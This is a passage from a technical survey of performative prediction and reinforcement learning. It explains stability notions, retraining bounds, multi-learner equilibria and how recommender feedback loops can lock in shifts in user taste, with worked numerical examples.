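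Farina and Perdomo also connect mixtures to the older theory by showing that if $\rho$ is at most 1, the average of the models in a mixture found this way is itself stable, so the learner can stop randomising.

### What a stable mixture promises

Farina and Perdomo describe a school system that offers help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A slightly lower prediction can therefore get a student help and abruptly raise their chance of graduating. If the system uses a stable mixture of models, no single model would have predicted the resulting outcomes better on average, so the system has no reason to retrain.

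This guarantee is less useful to a student. Two identical students can receive different predictions, and different help, because the draw gave them different models. Each model in the mixture may also be a poor fit for the outcomes it causes. In the traffic example, the forecasts end up near one half while every outcome is 0 or 1.

A stable mixture does not necessarily earn a high reward either. In the earlier example, listeners come to like whatever they hear most, so playing only jazz earns 1 per step and playing only pop earns 0.5. If the service draws the jazz policy with probability $p$ and the pop policy otherwise, the mixture is stable for every $p$, because each policy is the best response to the audience it creates. The mixture can earn anything from 0.5 to 1 per step, depending on $p$. The service also changes its listeners' tastes every time the draw changes, and the definition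 of stability includes no penalty for this.

The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model the learner has drawn. If they knew the probabilities and responded to the mixture instead, the environment map would have to take mixtures as inputs, and the proof above would not apply.

### Why the argument does not carry over to policies

A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would do better, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. Mandal defines its global gap as

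$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\big[V(\pi',\pi)-V(\pi,\pi)\big].$$

If only the rewards respond to deployment, the no-regret method still works when applied to occupancy measures. When the transitions respond too, the set of feasible occupancy measures changes from round to round. If the learner works with policies directly instead, the objective is no longer concave, as the usual no-regret guarantees require. Earlier research that Mandal cites shows that achieving low regret against arbitrarily changing transitions is computationally hard. If the learner sees only its own trajectories, even unlimited computing power doesn't make low regret achievable.

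A standard identity shows where the trouble comes from. The advantage of a rival $\pi'$ over the deployed policy $\pi$, in the environment $M(\pi)$, is

$$V(\pi',\pi)-V(\pi,\pi)=\sum_s d^{\pi'}_{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $d^{\pi'}_{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted time that the rival would spend in state $s$. This time changes with the transitions, and the learner can't observe it directly.

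Mandal therefore defines a weaker target, local stability, by replacing the time a rival policy spends in each state with the time the deployed policy spends there. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change to the policy would give a first-order improvement in value in the environment it has produced. The local and global gaps agree when there is only one decision, but can differ widely when there are several in sequence.

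### The survival chain

Mandal's example, which the AI model Fable 5 generated, is a chain of $H$ stages with two actions at each stage. One action is safe, meaning it always leads to the next stage. The other fails with probability $q$, and failure ends the episode with no reward. After surviving every stage, the learner collects a reward of 1 per step forever. In environment $A$, action 1 is safe at every stage, and in environment $B$, action 2 is. The environment map assigns each policy the environment in which it is less likely to survive every stage, or $A$ if there is a tie.

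In the simplest version, there are two stages and the wrong action is always fatal ($H=2$, $q=1$). A policy that takes action 1 with probability $y_1$ at the first stage and $y_2$ at the second survives with probability $y_1y_2$ in environment $A$ and $(1-y_1)(1-y_2)$ in environment $B$. The product of the two survival probabilities is at most one sixteenth, so the smaller one is at most a quarter. No policy therefore survives more than a quarter of the time in the environment it induces.

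Now take any mixture and look at the environments it produces. At least half the time they are all of one kind, either $A$ or $B$. If that kind is $A$, a rival that always takes action 1 survives at least half the time, and if it is $B$, a rival that always takes action 2 does. The best rival's survival probability therefore exceeds the mixture's by at least a quarter. With $\gamma=0.9$, surviving is worth $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)=8.1$, so every mixture has a global gap of at least 2.0. For other chains with at least two stages, Mandal proves that the global gap is at least

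$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{q^2H^2}{4}\Big\}.$$

Local stability is easy to achieve in the same chain. One policy takes action 1 slightly more than half the time at both stages, which produces environment $B$. Another does the same with action 2, which produces $A$. The local gap of an equal mixture of the two shrinks to zero as both policies approach an even split. At each stage, action 1 is then safe in half of the cases and action 2 in the other half, so changing one stage at a time gains nothing.

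A rival policy that always takes action 1 does better because it reaches the second stage only in environment $A$, where action 1 is safe again. The choices at the two stages succeed or fail together. The local gap does not reflect this because it is computed from the deployed policies' visits to the second stage, half of which occur in $A$ and half in $B$.

A policy can be exactly locally stable and still have the worst possible score. Always taking action 2 produces environment $A$, where action 2 is fatal. Switching to action 1 at the first stage alone would only postpone failure to the second stage. The policy never reaches the second stage, so changes there don't count toward the local gap. The local gap is therefore zero, even though always taking action 1 in this same environment would guarantee survival and earn 8.1.

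### How close a learner can get

Mandal proves that a learner can always approach local stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. The method applies Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards actions with high values, separately in each state. After deploying $\pi_t$, the learner sets

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,w_t(s)\,Q_t(s,a)\big),$$

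where $\eta$ is a step size, $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of each action in the current environment and $w_t(s)$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi_t$ spends in state $s$. These weights match the ones in the local gap, so low regret in every state adds up to a small local gap. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, the uniform mixture over $T$ policies has a local gap of at most

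$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}.$$

The gap shrinks slowly, as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With ten states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10, and guaranteeing a local gap of 1 takes about 69,000 deployments. The version that learns from samples must also be able to start trajectories from any state and action. A simulator allows this, but a music service can't choose a listener's history.

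Global stability requires a limit on how far the transitions can move. Mandal assumes that there are reference transitions $\bar P$ such that, for every policy, state and action, the next-state probabilities differ from $\bar P$ by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total. The transitions can change arbitrarily abruptly within this range, and the rewards can respond in any way. This condition is weaker than sensitivity, which limits how fast the transitions change.

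Under this condition the time that a rival would spend in each state is nearly the same in every round. The learner can drop the weights $w_t(s)$ from the update, and the global gap is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T\,(1-\gamma)^4}}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

More deployments reduce the first term but not the second, which is therefore a floor. The floor is zero if the transitions don't respond to deployment. With $\gamma=0.9$ the floor equals $900\,\epsilon_P$, so even a range of $\epsilon_P=0.01$ gives a floor of 9 out of a possible 10.

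Mandal argues that a gap proportional to $\epsilon_P$ is unavoidable if the learner observes only its own trajectories. In the supporting example, the learner makes a single decision among $K$ actions. All succeed half the time except one hidden action, which succeeds slightly more often when the policy gives it low probability and slightly less often when the policy gives it high probability. The theorem shows that, for some choice of hidden action, the expected gap is at least $\gamma\epsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$.

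But this theorem covers only learners with at most $K/(24\epsilon_P^2)$ journeys in total. With more data, a no-regret learner can reduce the gap to zero in this example, because there is only one decision. The theorem therefore limits how quickly a learner can become stable, unlike the survival chain, which limits how stable any mixture can be.

| Result for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_P=0.01$ | When it applies | Global gap |
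|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for unweighted Hedge | Any environment within the range, after very many rounds | at most 9 |
| Hidden action, $K=20$ | Learners with up to about 8,300 journeys | at least 0.011 |
| Two-stage survival chain, $q=0.01$ | Any mixture, however much data | at least 0.0002 |

The last two rows come from specific examples, and other environments may force larger gaps. Still, the first row is so far from the others that nobody knows how much stability a learner must give up when transitions respond abruptly but within a narrow range.

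### A signal that the model cannot change

Hardt takes a different approach to strong responses, one that needs no randomness but assumes a particular form of response. In the earlier example of a platform that predicts watch times, suppose that deploying predictions $f$ leads to an average watch time of

$$\alpha f^*+\beta f,$$

where $f^*$ is a stable signal, such as the quality of each video, that deployment doesn't affect. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of this signal and $\beta$ the strength of the feedback (not the smoothness constant above). With squared error and a penalty of $\delta f^2$ on large predictions, retraining gives

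$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

If $|\beta|<1+\delta$, which a large enough penalty ensures, the predictions converge to $\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}f^*$, a positive multiple of the stable signal.

In an example with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=1.5$ and $\delta=1$, we measure quality, predictions and watch time relative to the average, so they can be negative. For a video of quality 1, predictions that start at 0 go to 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156, and approach 2. Each round reduces the remaining distance to 2 by a quarter. Without the penalty, predictions would go to 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and grow without bound, as in the third counterexample of Perdomo and colleagues. The only stable prediction without the penalty is $1/(1-1.5)=-2$.

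| | Prediction for quality 1 | Resulting watch time | Prediction for quality −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised retraining | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Stable without the penalty | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Penalised retraining ranks the better video first, although its predictions are only half the actual watch times. It is not stable for the original loss, because retraining once without the penalty would raise the prediction from 2 to 4. The predictor that is stable for the original loss is perfectly accurate but ranks the videos backwards. It ranks the better video so low that people watch it less than the worse one, as predicted.

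The reversed ranking is also performatively optimal, provided that the remaining noise in watch time doesn't depend on the predictions, because its systematic error is zero and no predictor can do better than that. Stability and optimality are both the wrong targets here for a platform that wants to rank videos by quality, since the loss rewards accurate predictions regardless of how they come true. The penalty helps by leading retraining away from the stable point.

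Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. Write $\Delta_t=f_{t+1}-f_t$ for the change in the predictions from one round to the next. Since $f^*$ stays the same, each change is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous one. The platform can therefore compute

$$b=\frac{\langle\Delta_{t+1},\Delta_t\rangle}{\langle\Delta_t,\Delta_t\rangle},\qquad \beta=(1+\delta)\,b,\qquad \alpha f^*=(1+\delta)\,(f_{t+1}-b\,f_t),$$

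where the brackets denote the average product over all videos. In the example, the first two changes are 0.5 and 0.375. Their ratio is 0.75, which gives $\beta=2\times0.75=1.5$. The signal is $2\times(0.5-0.75\times0)=1$. The platform learns both without waiting for retraining to converge, and the method works even if retraining would diverge.

The estimate is exact only if nothing else changes between rounds. If interest in the videos rises by 10% before the second round for unrelated reasons, the second prediction is 0.925 instead of 0.875, and the platform estimates $\beta$ as 1.7. Sampling error also distorts the estimate, especially once the predictions have almost settled and differ little between rounds.

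The estimate can also correct rankings that are wrong because promotion affects some videos more than others. To do this, the platform makes a separate estimate for each video, so each estimate uses less data.

When only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the predictions then approach the direction of $f^*$ for any nonnegative $\beta$, unless they start out exactly opposite to it. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and $f^*$ by at most $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, this factor is 0.9, and reducing the tangent to a tenth of its initial value can take 22 rounds.

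The same reasoning covers language models that train partly on their own output, with human text as the stable signal. If each new training set is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the difference between the model's distribution and the human one shrinks by 10% each round. If developers also keep all earlier data and add new data in the same proportions, the difference shrinks only as $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it requires about a thousand times as many rounds. Both results assume unlimited data and human text that the models don't influence.

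In the video example, $\alpha f^*$ is the watch time that would result if the platform predicted zero for every video. Equating this with quality assumes that viewers' judgement in that situation is the one that should count. The formula also treats any change in taste caused by the predictions as part of the feedback $\beta f$, which disappears when the predictions do. If recommendations have a lasting effect on what people enjoy, $f^*$ isn't fixed. Retraining can still follow $f^*$ if it eventually settles, but the recovered signal will then be partly a result of the platform's own recommendations.

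## What if people respond slowly, or to several systems at once?

Suppose a music service switches from playing only pop to playing only jazz. Pop always earns 0.5 per track. Jazz earns 0.9 from listeners who have heard none lately and 0.3 from listeners who hear nothing else. In the basic model, the reward for jazz would drop to 0.3 at once, and the next round of retraining would switch the service back to pop. Now suppose listeners tire of jazz gradually, so that each month the reward moves a quarter of the remaining distance to its final value.

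| Months of jazz | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for jazz | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Better genre on current data | jazz | jazz | jazz | pop | pop |

Pop earns more than jazz from the audience that the new policy eventually produces, so the policy is not stable. But for the first three months, jazz earns more in the data, which makes the policy appear stable. The service would have to wait 15 months for the reward to come within 0.01 of its final value.

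Waiting for listeners to adjust fully before each decision doesn't always help. A service that did this would alternate between all jazz and all pop forever. With monthly retraining, it would settle into roughly two months of jazz for each month of pop. The only stable policy is a playlist that is two thirds jazz.

### Populations with a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave performative prediction this kind of memory. The new data distribution $d_t$ depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed model:

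$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

If the influence of the past fades quickly enough, repeatedly deploying the same model brings the population to a resting distribution that depends only on that model. A model is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on its own resting distribution. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is measured on its own resting distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition of optimality considers only deploying a single model permanently.

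When outcomes depend on earlier outcomes, the final response to a forecast can be much larger than the first one. In an example based on one by Brown and colleagues, each outcome equals 1 plus 0.6 times the previous outcome plus 0.6 times the deployed forecast. Raising the forecast by 1 raises the next outcome by 0.6, which is small enough to satisfy the convergence condition of the basic model. But if the forecaster keeps the higher forecast, the outcome eventually rises by $0.6/(1-0.6)=1.5$. With repeated retraining, each change in the forecast is 1.2 times as large as the last, so the forecasts grow without limit. If both multipliers are 0.4 instead, the forecasts converge to 5.

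Their convergence theorem therefore requires $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\kappa)<1$ instead of $\varepsilon\beta/\kappa<1$, where $\varepsilon$ now bounds how strongly the data respond to both the model and the previous data. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures do not require such conditions, even when the data depend on every model deployed so far.

### Retraining at once or waiting

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* applies the same idea to policies. The next rewards and transitions depend on both the deployed policy and the previous rewards and transitions. Suppose the environment changes by at most $\iota$ per unit of change in the policy, and by at most $m$ (for memory) per unit of change in the previous environment. If $m$ is below 1, the environment settles when the learner keeps deploying the same policy. The settled environment changes by at most $\iota/(1-m)$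 per unit of change in the policy, so with $m=0.9$ a policy's final effect can be ten times its immediate one.

Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining, all with the usual penalty on the occupancy measure. Immediate retraining computes a new policy after every deployment. Delayed retraining, which they adapt from Brown and colleagues, deploys the same policy $k$ times and then retrains on data from the last deployment only. Their own method, mixed delayed retraining, also deploys each policy $k$ times but retrains on data from all $k$ deployments.

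When the learner observes each environment completely, immediate retraining comes within $\delta$ of the stable occupancy measure after

$$\frac{\ln\!\big(\big[\tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{SA}\,\big]/\delta\big)}{\ln(2/(1+m))}$$

rounds. Delayed retraining needs only $\ln\big(\tfrac{2}{(1-\gamma)\delta}\big)$ retrainings, but each one takes

$$k=\frac{\ln(D/(\delta\iota))}{\ln(1/m)}$$

deployments, where $D$ is the most the environment can change in one round. Take ten states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.1$, $m=0.9$, $\iota=0.1$ and $D=1$. Immediate retraining then needs 115 retrainings and as many deployments. Delayed retraining needs 6 retrainings but 264 deployments. The penalty that its theorem requires is also smaller by a factor of about $\iota$, so delay costs time but can leave the policy closer to the original objective.

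Delayed retraining wastes the data from all but the last deployment. The mixed method works as follows:

1. Deploy the current policy $k$ times, so that the environment approaches its final response.
2. Take samples from every deployment, with each deployment contributing $v$ times as many as the one before.
3. Pool the samples, reweight each by how often the policy visited that state-action pair in that deployment, and solve the penalised problem.
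4. Deploy the resulting policy and start again.

The theorem requires $v$ to be greater than $1/m$. Each step back to an earlier deployment can increase the distance from the final environment by a factor of $1/m$, so the number of samples has to shrink by a larger factor. With $m=0.9$ and $v=1.2$, about a sixth of the samples come from the latest deployment when $k$ is large, so no deployment has to supply more than about a sixth of what delayed retraining takes from its last one. The saving is small when the environment adjusts quickly to each deployment. With $m=0.2$, for example, $v$ must exceed 5, and over 80% of the samples have to come from the latest deployment.

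Rank and colleagues tested the methods in a version of the earlier grid world, where a follower can overrule the learner's moves. After each deployment, the follower's policy moved either 50% or 15% of the way towards its new response. With $k=3$, $v=1.1$ and 1,000 recorded journeys per deployment, the mixed method settled fastest in both settings, even though it retrained a third as often as immediate retraining. All three methods' final policies earned similar rewards.

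The mixed method also performed best when the follower moved 85% or 95% of the way at once, where Rank and colleagues had expected immediate retraining to do better. They attribute this to the larger number of samples in each retraining, so the advantage may come more from reducing noise than from handling slow responses. They measured convergence as the distance from the average of each run's last ten occupancy measures, which shows how quickly a method settles but not how close it comes to a stable policy.

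In prediction, too, the choice between immediate and delayed retraining depends on whether time or computing is scarcer. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants fell into three equal groups. One group responded to the current model, and the others to the models from one and two rounds earlier. Immediate retraining always converged in fewer rounds, but delayed retraining needed fewer retrainings at the two lower sensitivities. At both, the models became accurate long before they stopped changing.

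The slow groups did worse in the meantime. At the middle sensitivity, the fastest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under immediate retraining, and 2.1% more under delayed retraining. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that delayed retraining would be fairer, but they found no clear advantage.

### When the world also changes by itself

A music service's data also change because of holidays, new releases and rival services. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of change:

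$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

In round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from an outside distribution $P_t$ that the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model as before. Each round therefore has its own stable model and optimal model. If these keep changing, a learner can only track them.

A fixed outside distribution makes it easier for retraining to converge. In an earlier example, the outcome was $1+1.5\theta$ and retraining diverged. If half the data instead come from people who ignore the forecast and whose outcome is always 0, retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\tfrac12(1+1.5\theta)$, and $\theta$ converges to 2. In general, if the outside share is always at least $\alpha$, the sensitivity only has to be below $\kappa/((1-\alpha)\beta)$.

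If the outcome in the outside group now rises by 0.1 a month, the stable forecast rises by 0.2 a month, because the people who do respond amplify the change. The retrained forecast follows it but eventually stays 0.8 behind.

Lee and Zrnic prove that the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the moving stable models by at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\rho}\left(\|\theta_1-\theta_1^{PS}\|+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}^{PS}-\theta_t^{PS}\|\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta}{\kappa}.$$

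Here $\theta_t^{PS}$ is the stable model in round $t$, and $L$ limits how fast the loss after deployment changes with the model. The sum is the total distance the stable model moves. If it moves slowly, last month's data are a good guide to this month, but the bound grows with every unpredictable jump in the outside distribution.

Their simulation, based on 30,000 credit records, shows both effects. When the outside group was redrawn at random each round, retraining did better if the group's share of the data shrank quickly. But if the group was fixed from the start, retraining did better when its share stayed large, and best when all the data came from it. So how much of the data a model influences matters less by itself than whether the rest stays fixed.

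### Corrupted and missing data

Fake accounts can distort a recommender's logs, and retraining on those logs can affect later rounds too. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* assumes an adversary can alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the logged steps, replacing the reward with any number and the next state with any other state.

A single altered reward can distort an average. For example, the mean of the rewards 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 15 is 3.4. Pollatos and colleagues propose finding the median, keeping the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of values closest to it and averaging those. With $\epsilon=0.2$, this method discards the 15 and returns 0.5. They apply it to the gradients used to solve the penalised problem, and mix some random exploration into each new policy so that the next log covers every action.

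Retraining then provably ends near a stable solution of the penalised problem. The part of the error due to corruption is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so halving it requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. More data cannot remove this part of the error, and it is unknown whether a better method could make it smaller.

In the experiment, a learner moved around an eight-by-eight grid where visiting a cell more often lowered that cell's reward. With 1% of the data corrupted, plain averaging made retraining oscillate, and larger false rewards made the oscillations larger. The robust version barely changed. Corrupting a larger share of the data hurt both methods. Deployment changed only the rewards, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case in which the transitions change too.

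Logs can also be misleading because they leave people out. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the observed outcomes can undermine the usual convergence guarantees. It proposes minimising the worst-case loss over a range of plausible repayment rates, and using records of previously accepted applicants to narrow that range.

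### Several learners at once

If several services retrain at once, each one's data depend on the others' policies as well as its own. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, using an environment that responds to all the policies together.

A performatively stable equilibrium is a set of policies from which no learner can gain by changing its own policy, if the environment and the other policies stay as they are. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can gain from such a change even when the environment responds to it. A Nash equilibrium is therefore the multi-learner counterpart of an optimal policy.

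In general, learners that keep reacting to each other may go in circles. Sahitaj and colleagues rule this out within any fixed environment by assuming that the game has a potential. This is a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a learner's own value whenever that learner alone changes its policy:

$$\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

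where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other learners' policies.

Two navigation services that each send their drivers down one of two roads play a potential game. Suppose the delay on a road equals the number of services using it. If both use the same road, each has a delay of 2, and a service that moves to the empty road cuts its delay to 1. The potential is minus the sum, over both roads, of $1+2+\dots+k$, where $k$ is the number of services on that road. The move raises the potential from −3 to −2, as much as it raises the service's own value. Every such improvement raises the potential, so services that improve one at a time must eventually stop.

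In the performative version, each set of policies produces its own game with its own potential. An update can raise the potential of the current game and then change the environment, so that some of the gain disappears. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium still exists if the rewards and transitions have finite sensitivities, $\omega_r$ and $\omega_p$. At such an equilibrium, a learner that counts the environment's response can gain at most

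$$\delta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\omega_r+\frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt S}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

per unit of change in its policy. With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.001, this is about 0.29.

The analysis covers two algorithms that each learner can run separately. In policy gradient ascent, a learner moves its policy a small step towards actions with higher values, then projects the result back onto valid probabilities. Natural policy gradient reweights actions by their advantage over the current policy, much like Hedge in the previous section. The measure of success is the largest gain any learner could make in the current environment, averaged over all rounds. A low average means that at least one round came close to a stable equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one.

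For gradient ascent, the bound contains one term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ and another that does not shrink with more rounds. The remaining term is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5}\sqrt{n^3A\,(n+1)\,S\,\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of learners and $A$ the number of actions. It disappears only if the environment stops responding. With two learners, four actions each and the other numbers as above, it comes to several million, although no learner could gain more than 10. It therefore tells us little about how the algorithm behaves in practice.

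Natural policy gradient has no such remaining term, so its whole bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Under further assumptions, its policies eventually converge to an exact stable equilibrium. But the bound grows as learners give less probability to their best actions, so bad starting policies can make convergence very slow. Adding a penalty on low probabilities removes this dependence.

Sahitaj and colleagues tested both algorithms on two simulated games, one about safe distancing and one about congestion. Stronger performative effects generally slowed gradient ascent. In the distancing game, the environment sometimes replaced the learners' actions. When it did so at a rate of 15%, gradient ascent got only close to an equilibrium and sometimes kept oscillating there. Natural policy gradient typically converged faster. The penalised version was faster still, but in some runs it settled where learners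 could still gain a good deal by switching policies.

They also extend repeated retraining to several learners, but only for games in which actions don't affect the transitions. Mandal proves that learners can still reach local stability in games without a potential function, no matter how the environment responds.

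## Can retraining lock in changes that it caused in its users?

Retraining can settle on a stable policy and leave users with tastes they would not have had if the platform had started slightly differently. This can happen even if nobody wants to change the users and each round of training only fits their current tastes.

### A small head start

Suppose a platform shows genre A with probability $x$ and genre B otherwise. A fifth of its users like A whatever the platform shows, and another fifth always like B. The rest come to like the two genres in proportion to how often they see them. The share of users who like A is then

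$$p=0.2+0.6x.$$

The platform earns 1 whenever a user likes what it shows. At each retraining it treats $p$ as fixed and adds an entropy penalty of weight $\tau$, which favours showing both genres. The best policy for the current users is

$$x'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{\tau}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Showing each genre half the time is always stable for this penalised objective, because users then split evenly and neither genre earns more. But retraining may not return to the even split after a small departure from it. Near the split, each round multiplies the distance from it by $0.3/\tau$. With $\tau=0.4$ the distance shrinks by a quarter, and with $\tau=0.1$ it triples.

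With $\tau=0.1$ and a start at $x=0.51$, retraining goes as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of showing A | 0.510 | 0.530 | 0.589 | 0.744 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Share of users who like A | 51% | 52% | 55% | 65% | 77% | 80% | 80% |

A start at 0.49 leads to the mirror image, in which the platform shows A with probability 0.003 and only 20% of users like it. The population is the same in both cases. The different starts could come from the launch catalogue or random variation in the first batch of data. A weaker penalty makes the final split more lopsided. With $\tau=0.25$, for example, the start at 0.51 ends with 70% of users liking A.

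Retraining also undoes small corrections. If engineers cut A to 60% of recommendations for one round, retraining would bring it back above 99% three rounds later. To prevent this, they would have to show B more than half the time, and retraining would then push users to the opposite extreme. In this example, only the retraining makes the change persist. Users' tastes follow the current policy, so users would split evenly again as soon as the platform held $x$ at one half.

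The objective in each round doesn't reward changing users' tastes. The platform still gains when tastes change, because the share of recommendations that users like rises from 50% to 80%, and a learner that anticipated this could pursue it deliberately. In the earlier example, where listeners like whatever they hear most, ending up with pop earned less than ending up with jazz. Here both outcomes earn the same, so the score doesn't show that the starting point determined which one occurred.

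### Why convergence guarantees rule out dependence on history

For $\tau$ above 0.3, retraining is a contraction. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds one quarter, so each round multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most $0.3/\tau$. If two platforms start with policies of 0.1 and 0.9 and $\tau=0.4$, their policies differ by at most 0.0025 after 20 rounds, and both approach 0.5. The condition that guarantees convergence therefore also makes the final policy independent of the starting one, so a theorem that assumes a contraction cannot describe a platform whose early policies have a lasting effect.

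Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, apply the same result to the rule by which a single user's interest in an item changes. They add that verifying that this rule is a contraction is almost always impossible in practice, because nobody knows the rule. Watching a policy settle can't replace this check, because with $\tau=0.1$ the policy settles within six rounds, but where it settles depends on where it started.

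Retraining can turn a small majority preference into a larger, lasting one, even when it converges to the same policy from every starting point. Suppose users lean slightly towards A, so that $p=0.25+0.6x$. If the platform showed both genres equally, 55% of users would like A. With $\tau=0.4$, retraining from any starting policy ends with the platform showing A about 70% of the time and 67% of users liking it.

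### Why the data look right

The model used by the platform that shows A 99.7% of the time predicts that 80% of users will like A, and 80% do. No other policy does better with these users on the penalised objective, so the policy is stable. A brief experiment that shows B to a few randomly chosen users would also favour the current policy, because their tastes formed under it and only 20% of them like B.

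These data are identical to those from a platform whose users had always preferred A by four to one. A single deployment gives $p$ at only one value of $x$, so it can't show whether $p$ depends on $x$. The logs from the early rounds show the rise from 51% to 80%, but a change in fashion could have caused the same rise. To find out whether the mix it showed was the cause, the platform would have to show a different mix for long enough, and to enough people, for tastes to respond.

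Comparisons between recommenders can suffer from the same problem. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, warn that tests on data from users who have already seen recommendations favour methods similar to the one that produced the data. For example, the film site MovieLens recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour, so similar methods will probably do well on public datasets drawn from the site.

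The data can also mislead when a platform tests a model on some people and then releases it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on how much worse the model can do after the release if both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the test group makes the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. In their example, drivers in San Francisco trust a routing app and behave as it predicts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the reverse. Retraining on the test group then creates what they call an "empirical echo chamber". The result does not imply that people usually react this way.

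A related limit applies when only the sample reacts. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate it with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). If these changes were reactions to a model's predictions, the model's loss on the original population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30, with 0.01 due to sampling error and 0.29 to the reaction. For comparison, predicting a 50% chance of staying unemployed for everyone would give a loss of 0.69. The records contain no predictions, so these figures do not measure a real effect.

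The limit grows with the number of people who react, so a job centre that helps more people by acting on its predictions learns less reliably about everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues find that the model fitted before anyone has reacted has the tightest guarantee. Later samples still help to estimate how many people react.

### Simulations of narrowing and sameness

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user whose interest in an item changes slightly each time the system shows it, in a direction that depends on whether the user clicks. The system showed 5 out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Under four of the five recommenders, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. Two of these four were standard learning methods designed to try items on which they have little data. The fifth recommender chose items at random and changed interests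 much more slowly.

Under the assumed rule, interest in any item that the system keeps showing eventually grows or falls without limit, even if the system picks items at random. The recommender affects only how fast this happens. A little random noise made an accurate recommender narrow interests faster, because it helped the system find the items for which interest reinforced itself most strongly. Regular exploration combined with a steadily growing catalogue worked better, because the system then did not have to show any one item forever. These results depend on interest reinforcing itself, and users growing bored of what they see would have the opposite effect.

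Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how a user's starting taste can decide the outcome. They measure the match between user and item on a scale from −1 to 1. Each time the system shows an item, the user's taste moves towards it if the match is positive and away from it if the match is negative. After $t$ showings of the same item, the match $c_t$ satisfies

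$$\frac{1}{c_t^2}-1=(1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{c_0^2}-1\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly each showing affects the user. With $\eta=0.1$, a user who starts at 0.1 reaches 0.70 after 24 showings and 0.996 after 50. A user who starts at −0.1 goes to −0.70 and −0.996. Two people who were almost indifferent have become opposites by seeing the same thing.

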